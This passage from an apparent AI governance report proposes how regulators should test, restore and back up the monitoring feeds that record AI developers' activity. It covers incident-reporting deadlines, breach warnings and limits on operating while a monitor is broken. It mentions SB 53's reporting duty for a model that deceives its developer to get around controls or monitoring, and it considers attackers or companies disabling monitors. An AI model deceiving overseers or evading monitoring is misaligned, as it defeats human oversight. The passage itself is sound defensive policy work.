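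Financial regulation offers a model for testing the rest of the channel. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, selected financial firms must have testers imitate real attackers against their live systems, normally at least every three years. Testers of an AI channel could try to interrupt or alter a feed within agreed limits, then measure how long the alarm takes to go off and how many test records survive. They could publish both numbers but give the details of any weakness only to the developer and the regulator. Three years between tests is too long for systems that change every few weeks, so testing should happen at least every year and after any major change to the recorder.

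### Who must warn whom

When an alarm turns out to be a breach, several laws may require the developer to report it. The AI Act and its code of practice set different deadlines for different kinds of harm:

| Rule | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |
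| Code of practice, most capable models | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| NIS2 | National authority or cyber response team | 24 hours for a first warning; 72 hours for a fuller report; a final report a month later |
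| US critical infrastructure rule (pending) | CISA | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a ransom payment |

The American rule implements a 2022 law called CIRCIA. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still under White House review on 10 November, more than a year after the legal deadline for finishing it. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), the rule would apply to many owners and operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Information technology is one of these sectors, so the rule may cover large AI developers.

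#### Failures that nobody has to report

Most of these rules require a report only after serious harm. If the hypothetical developer's feed fails for three weeks and nobody gets hurt, the failure probably does not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

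SB 53 comes closest to covering a compromised monitor. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The provision would not cover a manager who switches off the recorder. To close this gap, developers should also have to report any unexplained loss of monitoring that lasts longer than a set time, whether or not it caused harm.

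#### Warnings from the regulator

None of the rules in the table requires a regulator to warn companies when someone steals their data from the regulator. CIRCIA does require CISA to protect the reports it receives to the standard for moderate-impact federal systems. According to CERT-EU, the European Commission notified the data protection officers of EU bodies that might be affected by the March breach of the Commission's cloud accounts, but such notices cover only personal data.

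A fair rule would give both sides the same duties:

1. Within an hour of a reasonable suspicion, the side that may have been breached phones the other, and any witness or assessor whose keys could be affected. The call need only identify which keys and connections to stop trusting.
2. Within 24 hours, it sends a written notice with the systems and dates involved.
3. Within 72 hours, it lists the records that someone may have read or changed, even if the list is incomplete.
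4. It then sends weekly updates until the investigation ends.

The developer's systems record about 417,000 events in an hour, so a one-hour limit is less strict than it may sound. The first warning should be a phone call because an intruder like the one at the OCC could read an email. If the regulator suspects that the developer suppressed the feed, it should still warn the developer about stolen data but need not reveal what it is investigating.

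### Restoring a trustworthy record

Suppose that on 20 March the developer finds an intruder on its log server. The intruder's first trace dates from 9 March, and the server last passed an independent check on 2 March. An investigator should copy the server's disks and memory before anyone repairs it. A hasty clean-up can destroy evidence, as happened in Greece when Vodafone removed intruders' software early.

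The developer has to revoke every key the intruder could have reached or created, and replace the legitimate ones. The attackers who breached the Commission attached a new key to an existing account, so cancelling only the stolen key would have left them a way in. CERT-EU advises organisations that used the same compromised software to replace all the credentials it could have exposed. Someone should deliver the new public keys in person or by another trusted route, because a message signed with an old key could come from the intruder.

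To identify the last trustworthy record, the regulator should start from the earliest date the intruder could have arrived, which may be well before the first trace. It can trust the log up to 2 March. The 70 million records from the following week are doubtful, and the 110 million from 9 to 20 March are unreliable until other evidence supports them. Witnesses' copies of the top hashes can expose later changes to these records, but not false entries that the intruder fed in.

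**Rebuilding from independent copies.** If a second disc outside the company holds the same records, the regulator can check them against the witnesses' hashes. Network records and customers' receipts can fill some of the remaining gaps. The restored records should go into a separate file that lists each one's source, so that nobody later mistakes them for the originals.

**Officials should re-examine decisions that relied on doubtful data**, which is easy to neglect once the system is working again. If they list the hash of each record they use in a decision, they can search for every decision affected. They should start with decisions that could still do harm, such as permission to release a model, but also reopen penalties, because a false record can make an innocent company look guilty.

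Britain's Post Office scandal shows how long this last step can take. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, many of them on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that could show false shortfalls. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could also change branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 the High Court found that early versions of Horizon were not reliable, but most of the convictions stood until Parliament quashed them in May 2024.

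### Operating while a monitor is broken

Repairs take time, and the law has to specify what a company may do until they are finished. Such rules have applied to fishing vessels and lorries for years.

EU rules adopted in 2011 required a fishing vessel's satellite tracker to report the vessel's position at least every two hours. If the tracker failed, the captain had to report the position every four hours by other means. Once in port, the vessel could not leave until the tracker worked or the authorities gave permission. If the monitoring centre received nothing for 12 hours, it had to alert the captain or owner. If this happened more than three times in a year, the authorities had to have the tracker thoroughly checked.

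Some captains do turn off their tracking on purpose. Heather Welch and colleagues (2022) studied a different tracking system, designed mainly to prevent collisions. They looked for long gaps in the signal far from shore, where satellites would normally pick it up, and identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of deliberate disabling between 2017 and 2019. These gaps hid up to 6 per cent of the vessels' activity.

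A lorry's tachograph records its speed and its driver's working hours. When one breaks in the EU, the operator must have it repaired as soon as circumstances permit. If the lorry cannot return to base within a week, the operator must have the tachograph repaired during the journey. The driver writes down the missing hours by hand, and the authorities can ban the lorry from use if the operator misses the deadline.

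#### An equivalent for AI developers

Handwritten reports work because a driver has only a few facts to write down. Nobody can write out 10 million events a day, and in four hours the developer's systems produce about 1.7 million. The equivalent of the driver's paper is therefore a second recorder, with a manual report to tell the regulator what is running. Rules for the developer might look like this:

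| Time without a working main recorder | What the developer must do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Switch to the backup recorder | Run dangerous commands that neither recorder can capture |
| 15 minutes | Alert on-call staff at both organisations | Give agents new permissions |
| 4 hours | Send a signed report, then another every four hours, on active agents, processor use and safety alerts | Start a large training run or release a model |
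| 3 days | Complete the repair or obtain an extension | Run internal agents that can reach the internet |

The times are illustrative, and a regulator should adjust them after a trial. The order of the steps matters more. The developer cannot begin anything risky until the monitor works, but it does not have to abandon everything already under way.

The rules should also ensure that developers gain nothing from a missing record. American power plants that measure their own sulphur dioxide emissions must fill gaps in the data with estimates that become less favourable to the plant the more often its monitor fails. If an AI law limited computing use, a regulator could similarly count missing hours at full capacity. A ten-hour gap at a developer with 10,000 processors would count as 100,000 processor-hours, whatever the developer had used.

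#### Could an attacker shut down the service?

Under these rules, an attacker could try to stop a company's work by breaking its monitor. A criminal could threaten to do so for ransom, or a competitor could time an attack to delay a release. Much of this danger depends on the design.

Cutting the link to the regulator should not stop anything at first, because the recorder can store records until the link returns. At 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte disk holds 100 days of records. An attacker would have to keep the main recorder disabled for three days to trigger the strictest limits. The two recorders should have separate power, networks and administrators, so that one break-in does not disable both. An attacker who can get past all of this may be able to damage the service directly.

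The limits can also avoid disrupting people who depend on the service. A hospital that uses the developer's model to summarise medical notes could keep doing so with the backup recorder running, while the developer's own research agents stop. If both recorders fail, the regulator could allow essential services to continue for a short, fixed period with an inspector on site.

Exemptions need a limit too, because a company could break its own monitor and blame an attacker. The regulator could require evidence of the attack within a few days and, as with fishing vessels, order a full inspection after repeated failures. Some honest developers will still lose a few days' work when their monitors are attacked. That is acceptable for agents that can break into other companies, but an attack on a monitor would be a poor reason to switch off a hospital's software.
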